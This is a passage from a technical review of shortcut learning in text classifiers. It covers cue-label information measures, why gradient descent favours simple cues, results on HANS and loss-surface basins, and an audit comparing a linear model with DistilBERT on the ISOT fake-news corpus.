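The ISOT audit also states the problem for cues that don't have just two values. It treats each article as a combination of content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", s, made up of the publisher's style and formatting. The relevant quantity is the mutual information between s and the label y:

I(s; y) = Σ p(s, y) · log₂ [ p(s, y) / (p(s) · p(y)) ]

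The mutual information between cue and label is the average, over all combinations of the two, of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues calculated for words. It is zero if cue and label are independent. With two equally common labels and two equally common cue values, it is 0.28 bits at a = 0.8, out of the 1 bit needed to determine the label.

The audit argues that if I(s; y) is much higher in the benchmark than in use, the benchmark error rate is a biased estimate of the error rate in use. Using a larger dataset or model does not remove the bias. For S and D, the bias in accuracy is the difference between a in the benchmark and a in use, multiplied by the model's accuracy gap between aligned and conflict items.

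Mutual information alone can't give that figure, because it measures how well the cue predicts the label, not how much a model relies on the cue. It also ignores direction. At a = 0.2, the cue usually points to the wrong label, but cue and label still share 0.28 bits because anyone who knew about the reversal could invert the rule. S would score 35.6% in this case and D 74.4%. A benchmark can therefore have the same mutual information between cue and label as the conditions of use and still be badly misleading.

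In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) use information theory to estimate how much of a task is left once the cues are accounted for. They train one classifier on simple features, such as the proportion of punctuation marks, and another on the full text, then subtract the second classifier's loss from the first's. The loss is the average negative log probability that a classifier gives to the right label. They interpret the difference as the information the task-relevant content carries about the label.

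Their derivation assumes that the cue is independent of the task-relevant content. This assumption fails when the content determines the label and the cue predicts it. At a = 0.8, for example, content that determines the label carries 1 bit of information about it, but with perfect classifiers the subtraction would give only 0.72 bits. The result is better understood as the information the text adds once the cue is known.

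### Several cues and changing accuracies

The weighted average is exact for a given test set. Using it to predict the score on another set assumes that the accuracies on aligned and conflict items stay the same. Newspaper reviews, for instance, may be harder to classify than fan-site reviews, which would lower both accuracies. Aligned items also include both positive reviews with the name and negative reviews without it. If a model classifies one of these groups better than the other, its accuracy on aligned items can change with the mix of the two, even when the value of a stays the same.

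Keeping the groups separate avoids this second difficulty. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MultiNLI into six groups, by label and by whether the example contains a negation word such as "never". A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the groups, weighted by each group's share of the test set. Its accuracy on the group where it does worst, called the worst-group accuracy, is the lowest score that any mixture of the groups can produce.

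Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT once in the standard way and once with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. With early stopping, the standard model had higher average accuracy (82.8% vs. 81.4%) but lower worst-group accuracy (66.0% vs. 77.7%). Because 77.7% was the second model's lowest score on any group, it must have scored at least that on the group where the standard model scored 66.0%. Replacing a random 11% of the ordinary test set with more items from that group would therefore reverse the models' order on average accuracy.

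The number of groups grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten two-valued cues and two labels make 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty in a real test set. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) therefore examines one word at a time. It divides the items containing the word into those with the word's usual label and those with any other label, and tests whether the model is more accurate on the first set. But an item can have the usual label for one word and not for another, so the accuracy gap for a single word may partly reflect other cues.

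In ISOT, the cues are spread across the publishers' whole style of writing, so items can't be sorted by a short list of them. When the audit deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights from a linear model's vocabulary and retrained it, F1 fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. For diffuse cues like these, sorting items by whether a deliberately limited classifier gets them right, as Gururangan and colleagues did, gives an approximate division into aligned and conflict items.

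Teney and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression with any number of cues. They model each cue as the target value plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the training distribution and the shifted one. Under their assumptions, adding a cue lowers the regression's expected loss on matched data and raises it on shifted data if the shift is large enough.

### Rankings that survive a mild shift

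Whether S and D change order also depends on the size of the shift. If the benchmark has a = 0.9 and a second test set has a = 0.8, S comes first on both. A researcher might conclude that the ranking is robust, although the cue is only weaker in the second set and a is still above the crossing point.

This seems to be a common fault in tests of robustness. Across many shifted test sets, models with higher matched accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a cue, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading shifted datasets they audited show the pattern, so an unchanged ranking on one of these datasets is weak evidence that the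 models don't use shortcuts.

Average accuracy on a shifted test set can also hide a reversal in the order of models on part of that set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher matched accuracy tend to have lower accuracy. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. Such a search can find reversals by chance, but the items in these subsets also shared meaningful features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

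### When the cue will hold in use

If 90% of the items a company classifies will be aligned, S is the better choice, with about 10 errors per hundred compared with D's 17. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* similarly argues that favouring a word's usual label is justified when the goal is the highest accuracy on all items containing that word. Mishra and Arunkumar also consider plain accuracy adequate for applications that are unlikely to meet unusual inputs or misleading cues, such as a robot in a factory.

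Often nobody knows a in advance. Because both scores are linear in a, the average number of errors depends only on a's expected value, and S makes fewer if that value is above 0.79. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. At a = 0.8, 91% of S's errors are on conflict items, compared with 30% of D's, so S's errors would mainly affect reviewers who liked a film without the actor or disliked one with him.

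## Why training often settles on a shallow rule

An artefact inflates a model's score only if the model has learned to rely on it. Neural networks often do so even when the intended rule would fit the training data better. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is much of the reason. At each step, it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It never compares complete decision rules, so a model can come to rely on a feature that lowers the loss early and never rely as much on the others.

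### How a cue uses up the training signal

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, each item pushes the model's output towards the correct answer with a strength of 1 − p. This strength is 0.5 when p = 0.5 but only 0.01 when p = 0.99, so items the model already classifies correctly with high confidence have almost no further influence on it.

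Suppose a cue points to the right label in 900 of 1,000 training items, and the intended feature does so in all of them. At the start, the model gives the right label a probability of 0.5 on every item. The total push towards the intended feature is 500, and the net push towards the cue is 450 − 50 = 400. If the model learns only the cue, it stops changing when it gives the label the cue points to a probability of 0.9. The 900 aligned items then push towards the cue with a total strength of 90, and the 100 conflict items push equally hard against it. The push towards the intended feature has fallen from 500 to 180, and half of it comes from the conflict items. With a cue that is right in 990 items, it would fall to about 20.

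*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect, in which learning one feature removes most of the gradient for another. In its simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. The classes differed along both axes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use only the horizontal axis. Longer training, another optimiser and standard regularisers such as dropout did not restore the curved boundary. The paper's proof covers a simplified case with two classes, two features and a very wide network.

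In the example with 1,000 items, the first push towards the intended feature was stronger than the push towards the cue. If both were equally easy to extract from the input, the model would learn the intended feature faster. The model learns the cue first only if the cue is easier to extract.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of items in which the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. The researchers varied availability by amplifying a feature, which makes its values larger or repeats it in the input, and by nesting it inside nonlinear transformations that the model has to undo.

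In one study, researchers built artificial datasets, each with a core feature that had a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut feature that was no more predictive but more available. Since even an ideal classifier would make some use of a correlated cue, they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier did. When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias toward the shortcut.

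Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with a single hidden layer. If the hidden units are linear, the network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. If the units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

availability × μ, where predictivity = ½ · (1 + erf(μ/√2))

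Here erf is the error function, and μ grows with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.7 to μ ≈ 0.52. By this formula, a cue that is right 70% of the time outweighs a feature that is right 90% of the time once the cue is about 2.4 times as available.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof approximates the ReLU network, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the difference could be small. The experiments show large biases, but they used images and lists of numbers rather than text. Despite the result for linear networks, linear text classifiers can still give weight to an artefact because it is predictive, as fastText did with the wording of SNLI's hypotheses.

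Many cues in text may be highly available. A classifier can detect an actor's name from one or two words wherever they occur, but it may have to combine words from several sentences to find out what a reviewer thought of a film.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, a tendency known as simplicity bias. It is often useful, and many researchers think it explains why very large networks generalise instead of memorising their training data. It becomes harmful when a dataset contains a cue to the label that is simpler than the task.

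*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme bias toward simple features. In one dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, and either half was enough to determine the label. Four standard image networks relied on the digits, the simpler half. On two artificial datasets, networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature, and adding more of the complex features did not change this.

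Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on images in which several cues, such as colour, shape and size, each predicted the label perfectly. All three relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of cues by how heavily the networks relied on them was much the same from run to run. Scimeca and colleagues found that far more weight settings use colour than use the other cues, so training is more likely to arrive at one that uses colour. They attribute the larger number of settings to colour having a shorter description.

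Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence for language in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made altered copies of a text dataset that preserved statistical relations only among groups of tokens (words or pieces of words) up to a chosen size. Using these copies, they showed that transformers first learn relations among a few tokens and keep learning relations among many after progress on the simpler ones has stopped. For example, "awful" by itself suggests a negative review, but the effect of "not" depends on the words around it.

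Transformers also tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one part of the input rarely changes the output. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that this tendency makes transformers fundamentally less able to learn some logical functions from noisy inputs. Sensitivity matters for negation, since removing "didn't" from "I didn't like this movie" reverses the opinion. However, it is uncertain how far results about logical functions apply to sentiment classification.

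The most complete proof that a network can learn a simple cue instead of the intended rule is for a small artificial task. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study strings of +1s and −1s whose label depends on whether the first two entries differ. Neither entry predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third entry is a cue that agrees with the label in most strings. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. The aligned items, where the cue agrees with the label, then have so little loss left that learning slows down while the intended rule is still suppressed. Accuracy eventually approaches 100% on aligned items and 0% on conflict items, where the cue disagrees with the label, even though the network has seen roughly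 enough data to learn the intended rule without the cue.

The proof assumes that the share of conflict items shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. Preliminary experiments by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that if the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the intended rule too, but does not forget the cue.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models develop during training, raises the possibility that networks learn some patterns first because they are disproportionately frequent, rather than because they are simple, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data people collect. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because a cue such as a stock opening is both simple and common.

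### How rare a cue can be

A cue can be effective even when it is rare. In the experiment with planted actor names, GPT-2 relied on the names almost entirely when they appeared in 1% of the training reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues also found a substantial effect at 0.1%, which is about 25 reviews.

They then varied the cue's purity, the share of reviews containing the cue that have its usual label. With each name in 0.1% of the reviews and a purity of 80%, a name appeared in roughly 20 reviews of one class and 5 of the other. Accuracy on reviews with a misleading name still fell by 4 percentage points. One reason so few examples were enough may be that the task was hard for GPT-2. It averaged only 77% accuracy on the reviews with their original names, so there was a lot of loss left that using the names could reduce.

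Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affected the label inside GPT-2. The first layer retrieved information about the name. In the last layers, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, passed it directly to the position where GPT-2 produces the label. To test this route, they ran GPT-2 on positive reviews containing a random name and replaced only the activations along the route with those the planted "negative" name would have produced. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. Putting the "negative" name itself in the reviews lowered it to 63.5%, so the route accounted for more than half of the effect.

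### When conflict items change the rule

If training data contain conflict items, a model can't fit all the data with the cue alone, but it may memorise those items instead of learning the task. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a simulated task with a feature that always gave the right label and a shortcut that usually did. The trained model used the shortcut where it worked and overfitted the remaining items, which does not help with new conflict items. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not simply stopped too early.

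The paper's explanation is that training with cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the largest margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training items. The shortcut's values were large, so small weights on it could create a wide margin. Amplifying the shortcut had made it more "available", in Hermann and colleagues' terms.

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length to minimise is

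L(rule) + N · D(rule)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training items, and D the average number of extra bits per label because the rule's predictions are imperfect. If the intended rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total description once there are more than 100,000 items.

This qualifies the point that more data of the same kind does not remove an artefact. A larger set also contains more conflict items, which can make the intended rule worthwhile. If the training data have no conflict items, the intended rule compresses them no better than the artefact does, however much data there is. More data can also do harm. In a second scenario, Marty and colleagues predict that a network will first use the intended feature and later, with much more data, switch to a complex cue that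 identifies each item's source. A publisher's house style could be such a cue. Networks trained on images of coloured and watermarked digits followed the predicted sequence, but text classifiers may not behave so much like ideal compressors.

A model also needs enough capacity to use conflict items. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of a list of five whole numbers as odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the cue agreed with the label in 90% of the training lists, 23 of 30 two-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy on conflict items at some point in training, compared with none of 30 one-layer transformers.

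By the end of training, conflict items produced gradients about 9 to 17 times as large as those of aligned items. In the one-layer models the ratio was 8.8, and the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. One would expect these figures if training had stalled, since there were nine aligned items for every conflict item and the total gradients of the two groups would roughly cancel. A large gradient from the conflict items was therefore not enough to stop these models from relying on the shortcut.

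None of the 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned the sum rule when the cue agreed with the label only half the time and so carried no information. Chou and Hoang suggest that learning the cue first can help a capable model, because the aligned items then stop contributing to training and the conflict items dominate it. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The task is also far from ordinary text classification, so the result is not a reason to leave artefacts in a dataset.

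### Activation functions and optimisers

Some of the bias comes from design choices that developers could change. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with activation functions optimised for particular goals. Their images combined a digit with a photograph, either of which predicted the label. A network with ReLUs relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The same kind of network relied much more on the photographs when its activation function was optimised for them.

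Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how well the architecture suits the data and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. But to optimise the function, they needed validation images in which only the desired feature was informative, so they had to know which feature to favour. If training continued long enough, the network still ended up relying mainly on the digits. The experiment used simple networks, not transformers.

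The optimiser also affects which rule a model learns. Developers usually calculate each training step from a small random batch of items, which makes the steps noisy. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives conditions under which this noise favours the intended features, while training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that training in batches favours shortcuts, but their proof requires very large batches. These add little noise, so the two results may be compatible.

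*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) shows theoretically that, when training transformers, the optimiser SAM has a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent. SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, and it learns the different directions of variation in the data at more even rates.

### One hundred models with nearly the same score

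Separate training runs can settle on different rules even with the same architecture, optimiser and data. The clearest evidence comes from HANS, an NLI test set that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. It targets three shallow rules, each of which predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in a certain way.

| Shallow rule | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly treated as entailed |
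|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

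HANS also contains aligned items, on which each rule gives the right answer.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classification layer and the order of the training items. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set. On 72% of the items, the models were either all correct or all incorrect.

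The same models varied widely on HANS. One kind of conflict item swaps subject and object, as when the premise says the doctor visited the lawyer and the hypothesis says the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary test score therefore gave almost no indication of whether a particular model could tell who had visited whom. A researcher who compares two architectures on conflict items using one run of each may be measuring random variation between runs.

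McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because many different weight settings fit MultiNLI about equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one a model ends up with. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), a study of how language models learn English syntax, also examines rules that differ between runs and argues that the training data determine which rule a model favours.

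The variation between runs seems to conflict with Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks consistently rely on the same cue, but it did not extend to all of HANS. No run scored above 4% on the conflict items with a passive premise, such as "The senators were helped by the managers". Perhaps chance matters mainly when the two rules are similarly easy to learn.

### Separate basins in the loss surface

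In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the MultiNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had released to examine whether models with different rules occupy different regions of the loss surface. The loss surface assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. A basin is a region of low loss in which the loss does not rise along a straight line between models.

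To compare two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they mixed the weights in varying proportions, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, and measured the loss of each mixture. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

Barrier height can miss a hill between two valleys. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends of the path, 0.40 a quarter of the way along, 0.48 in the middle and 0.40 at three-quarters. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, although there is a hill 0.08 high between the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any part of the path, which is 0.08 in this example.

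Grouping the models by convexity gap produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster behaved like bag-of-words models, which ignore word order, so they did badly when a hypothesis rearranged the words of its premise. The larger cluster did better on those items but tended to follow the constituent rule, which requires some awareness of grammar. Neither cluster had fully learned the intended task. Although the method used only the loss on ordinary MultiNLI items, it predicted performance on HANS far better than did the sharpness of the loss minimum each model reached.

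Juneja and colleagues then tested whether the models relying on word overlap just needed more training. They used Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, where they had found similar clusters. Some models near the edge of the word-overlap cluster drifted towards the other cluster. Models nearer the centre moved even closer to it.

The barrier could explain why a model stays with a shallow rule. Gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, so a model deep in a basin tends to move further down, and leaving by a direct route would mean passing through higher loss. Noise from random batches may be enough to move a model out if it is near the edge, but not if it is in the middle. A curved path of low loss may still exist when the straight line crosses a barrier, but a model that already has low loss gets little gradient to guide it along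 such a path.

### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can help a model learn from rare training examples that contradict a shallow rule. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MultiNLI without pretraining, and it scored 49.9% on HANS, which is chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%. RoBERTa-large, a larger model with about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 77.1%.

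Tu and colleagues found that these models depended on a few examples in the fine-tuning data to learn that word overlap is unreliable, rather than having already learned it from their pretraining text. In 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, every word of the hypothesis is in the premise but the label is not entailment, as in the conflict items in HANS. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment pairs with the most overlap (6.4% of the training data), most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect.

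The results with planted actor names fit this account. GPT-2 was pretrained too, but in the main experiments each name appeared with only one label, so it had no conflict items to learn from.

Longer fine-tuning also helped in Tu and colleagues' experiments, which seems to contradict Juneja and colleagues. BERT's accuracy on ordinary development items levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on conflict items in the training set took more than 15 passes to get close to zero. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary development items levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the conflict items.

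Both findings can be true. Tu and colleagues report averages over five runs, which can rise if some models improve while others stay stuck on the shallow rule. The datasets also differ. Juneja and colleagues tracked longer training on QQP, where Tu and colleagues saw much less benefit from it. Their BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS-QQP, a test set of question pairs with the same words in a different order, compared with 33.5% in earlier work with shorter fine-tuning. BERT trained from random weights scored 40.6%, so pretraining did not help here.

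QQP contains conflict items, including 247 pairs that have exactly the same words but different meanings. Tu and colleagues suspected that models need more examples to learn the PAWS pairs, many of which are long and complicated. In one PAWS pair, the first question is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second swaps "poor" and "rich". When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on 11,990 items from each test set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

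## Which models gain most: comparisons repeated with the artefact removed

On standard benchmarks, fine-tuned transformers usually come first. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Galke, Diera and colleagues, 2022) compared 57 methods for giving a text one label, and none did better than a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on the same data. A simple network with one hidden layer, using only word counts, also beat many newer methods that build a graph of words and documents.

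Galke and colleagues checked that all the methods had the same training and test items but did not remove any artefacts, so their ranking could partly reflect how well each method uses cues. Testing this requires repeating a comparison with the cue removed or changed. Researchers have done this for fake-news detection, generative classifiers and, in a rather different way, a method based on file compression.

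### A linear model and a transformer on fake news

The ISOT misinformation corpus has 21,417 real articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 fake ones. Every article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes. The real articles have the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while the fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* reports that a classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000.

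The articles themselves also contain cues. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles in a random split have an exact copy in the training set. But removing the name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a text-only logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981. With just 543 training articles, it still scored 0.933. Its largest weights were on words that reflect house style, such as "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "featured" and "getty" (from image credits) for fake ones.

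The audit then compared two models on the cleaned corpus. One was a linear classifier that used single words and pairs of adjacent words and had performed best of four linear models on the validation set. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million parameters. On a random split, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.9993 and the linear model 0.9905. In a test set of 7,766 articles, that is about 5 errors for DistilBERT and 68 for the linear model.

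The audit's second comparison used a topic-disjoint split, in which no subject supplies both training and test articles. The models trained on Reuters' political news and on fake articles with the subjects "News", "politics" and "left-news". They were then tested on Reuters' world news and on the fake articles with the remaining subjects. The linear model now scored better on every measure.

| Measure | Linear, random split | DistilBERT, random split | Linear, topic-disjoint | DistilBERT, topic-disjoint |
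|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.9905 | 0.9993 | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| F1 with the best possible cutoff | 0.992 | 0.9997 | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.948 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 0.987 | 0.965 |

### Prior-matched F1

Some of the fall in F1 comes from the change in the share of fake articles, known as the class prior, rather than from the models recognising them less well. Fake articles make up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the topic-disjoint one. When fake articles are rarer, the same false alarm rate gives lower precision, and so lower F1.

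The linear model's precision and recall imply that it caught about 1,250 of the 1,310 fake articles and wrongly flagged about 530 of the 9,700 real ones. Its precision was 70%, although it flagged only about 5.5% of the real articles.

Prior matching restores the original proportions. The audit kept all the fake articles in the topic-disjoint test set and randomly drew m real ones, where

m = (number of fake articles) × (1 − π) / π

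and π is the share of fake articles in the random test set, 0.461. This gives about 1,530 real articles. The audit calculated F1 on the smaller set, repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results. With the same 5.5% rate of false alarms, the linear model wrongly flags only about 84 real articles, and its F1 rises from 0.807 to 0.943. Most of its apparent collapse came from the change in proportions.

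DistilBERT's F1 rises from 0.259 to 0.689, but labelling every article fake would score 0.631 on the same set. DistilBERT identifies nearly all the fake articles, but it also labels about 77% of Reuters' world news as fake.

Prior matching does not change a model's cutoff, the score above which it labels an article fake. A model that ranks articles well but has a badly placed cutoff will still have a low prior-matched F1. This was part of DistilBERT's problem, since the best possible cutoff would have raised its ordinary F1 to 0.802. The linear model would still have been ahead, with 0.889.

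The linear model also scores higher on average precision and ROC-AUC, which don't depend on a cutoff, though by smaller margins. Average precision tends to fall when positive items become rarer, although the audit wrongly treats it as unaffected by the class prior. The linear model's drop in average precision from 0.9995 to 0.948 therefore overstates how much worse it became at ranking. The comparison between the two models is still fair because they had the same test set.

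### How far the fake-news result can be trusted

The audit used five DistilBERT training runs with different random seeds, because a single run can be misleading. On the topic-disjoint split, their average precision had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The best run reached 0.923, which is below the linear model's 0.948 but above logistic regression's 0.902. The results therefore don't show that every linear model beats every transformer on this split.

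DistilBERT's validation F1 averaged 0.9999 over the five runs, but its test F1 averaged 0.26. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, which is unavoidable when a developer has no labelled data from the new topics. A developer who chose between the two models by validation score would have picked DistilBERT.

The audit concludes that DistilBERT had learned the publishers' style more thoroughly than the linear model had. The topic-disjoint split does not test this cleanly, because the real articles in both the training and test sets come from Reuters. A model that relied only on Reuters' house style should have recognised Reuters' world news, so DistilBERT must have relied at least partly on something that differs between political and world news, perhaps the vocabulary of American politics. When the audit split the corpus by date instead, which changes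 house style very little, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.992 and remained ahead of the linear model.

According to the audit, the subject field reflects topic, type of publication and time of collection, so the split changes all three at once. DistilBERT's input also included punctuation and digits, while the linear model's contained only letters. In the audit's view, this can't explain DistilBERT's worse result, since the extra information should have helped it. But extra information can include extra cues, as when RoBERTa could use line breaks that DeBERTa's tokenizer discarded. The audit also tested only one transformer and didn't search for better settings.

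A final test used LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. After training on all of ISOT, DistilBERT had a ROC-AUC of 0.569 on LIAR, the linear model 0.562 and logistic regression 0.540, where random guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which is correct for 56.4% of the statements. DistilBERT again ranked first, but its lead over the linear model is too small to mean much.

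This is good evidence that none of the models learned a general ability to recognise false claims. It is weaker evidence about publishers' style, because LIAR's statements average 18 words while ISOT's articles average 415. The audit suggests repeating the test on another corpus of full articles.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the text, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, p(x | y), and then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label:

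p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Naive Bayes, which treats the words of a text as independent given the label, is the best-known generative classifier. A language model can classify texts in the same way without that assumption. Developers put a marker for the label in front of each training text and train the model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each marker and choose the label that makes the text most probable.

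Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less likely to rely on a cue because they have to predict the whole text. A discriminative model that has learned the cue has little left to learn from most training items, as in gradient starvation, whereas a generative model still has to learn to predict the rest of the text. Li and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that those from items that fit the cue soon vanished in the discriminative model. In the generative model, they stayed about as large as those from the other items.

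Generative classifiers had the best scores under distribution shift on all five main benchmarks. Four are image datasets. The fifth, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or not toxic, and mentions of identities such as "female" or "Muslim" partly predict the label. With groups defined by label and identity, the generative model's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for a standard transformer encoder and 58.1% for the best discriminative method. However, its overall accuracy was 79.8%, about 11 points below the standard encoder's.

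### When a generative model ignores the cue

Li and colleagues used artificial data to study when generative classifiers do better than discriminative ones, and when they do worse. They compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that models each class as a normal distribution, with logistic regression, a discriminative method. Each item had a core feature drawn from a normal distribution with mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and standard deviation σ. It also had a cue, equal to +B or −B, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features.

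With σ = 0.15, LDA gave the cue almost no weight, while logistic regression relied on it heavily until trained on thousands of items. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both matched and shifted data.

The change follows from how LDA weights features. With unlimited data, each feature's weight is the difference between its two class means divided by its variance within a class. A core value of +1 therefore adds 2/σ² to the log-odds of the positive label, which is 89 for σ = 0.15 and 5.6 for σ = 0.6. The cue has class means of ±0.8B and a within-class variance of 0.36B², so it adds or subtracts 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 in both cases. Its influence is therefore negligible relative to the core feature's at σ = 0.15 but substantial at σ = 0.6.

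A cue that is right 90% of the time should contribute only ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the log-odds. LDA therefore gives the cue about twice the weight it should, which does no harm as long as the core feature is extremely reliable. With σ = 0.6, LDA would classify about 63% of conflict items correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that weighted the cue correctly.

Noise also affects which classifier does better. With only 32 training items, LDA tended to do better on both matched and shifted data when the noise was strong, because logistic regression overfitted the noise. When the noise was weak, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression was better on matched data and LDA on shifted data, the same pattern Li and colleagues found on CivilComments. They conclude that neither kind of classifier is always better.

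### A matched test with the opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that LDA and logistic regression differ in how they are fitted, as well as in one being generative and the other discriminative. LDA calculates its solution directly from a formula, whereas logistic regression approaches one step by step. Kasa and colleagues therefore compared two small neural networks of nearly the same size, a discriminative one with 17,410 parameters and a generative one, MADE, with 18,440. MADE models the features one at a time, each given the label and the features before it. Both networks had the same training data, optimiser, batch size and stopping rule.

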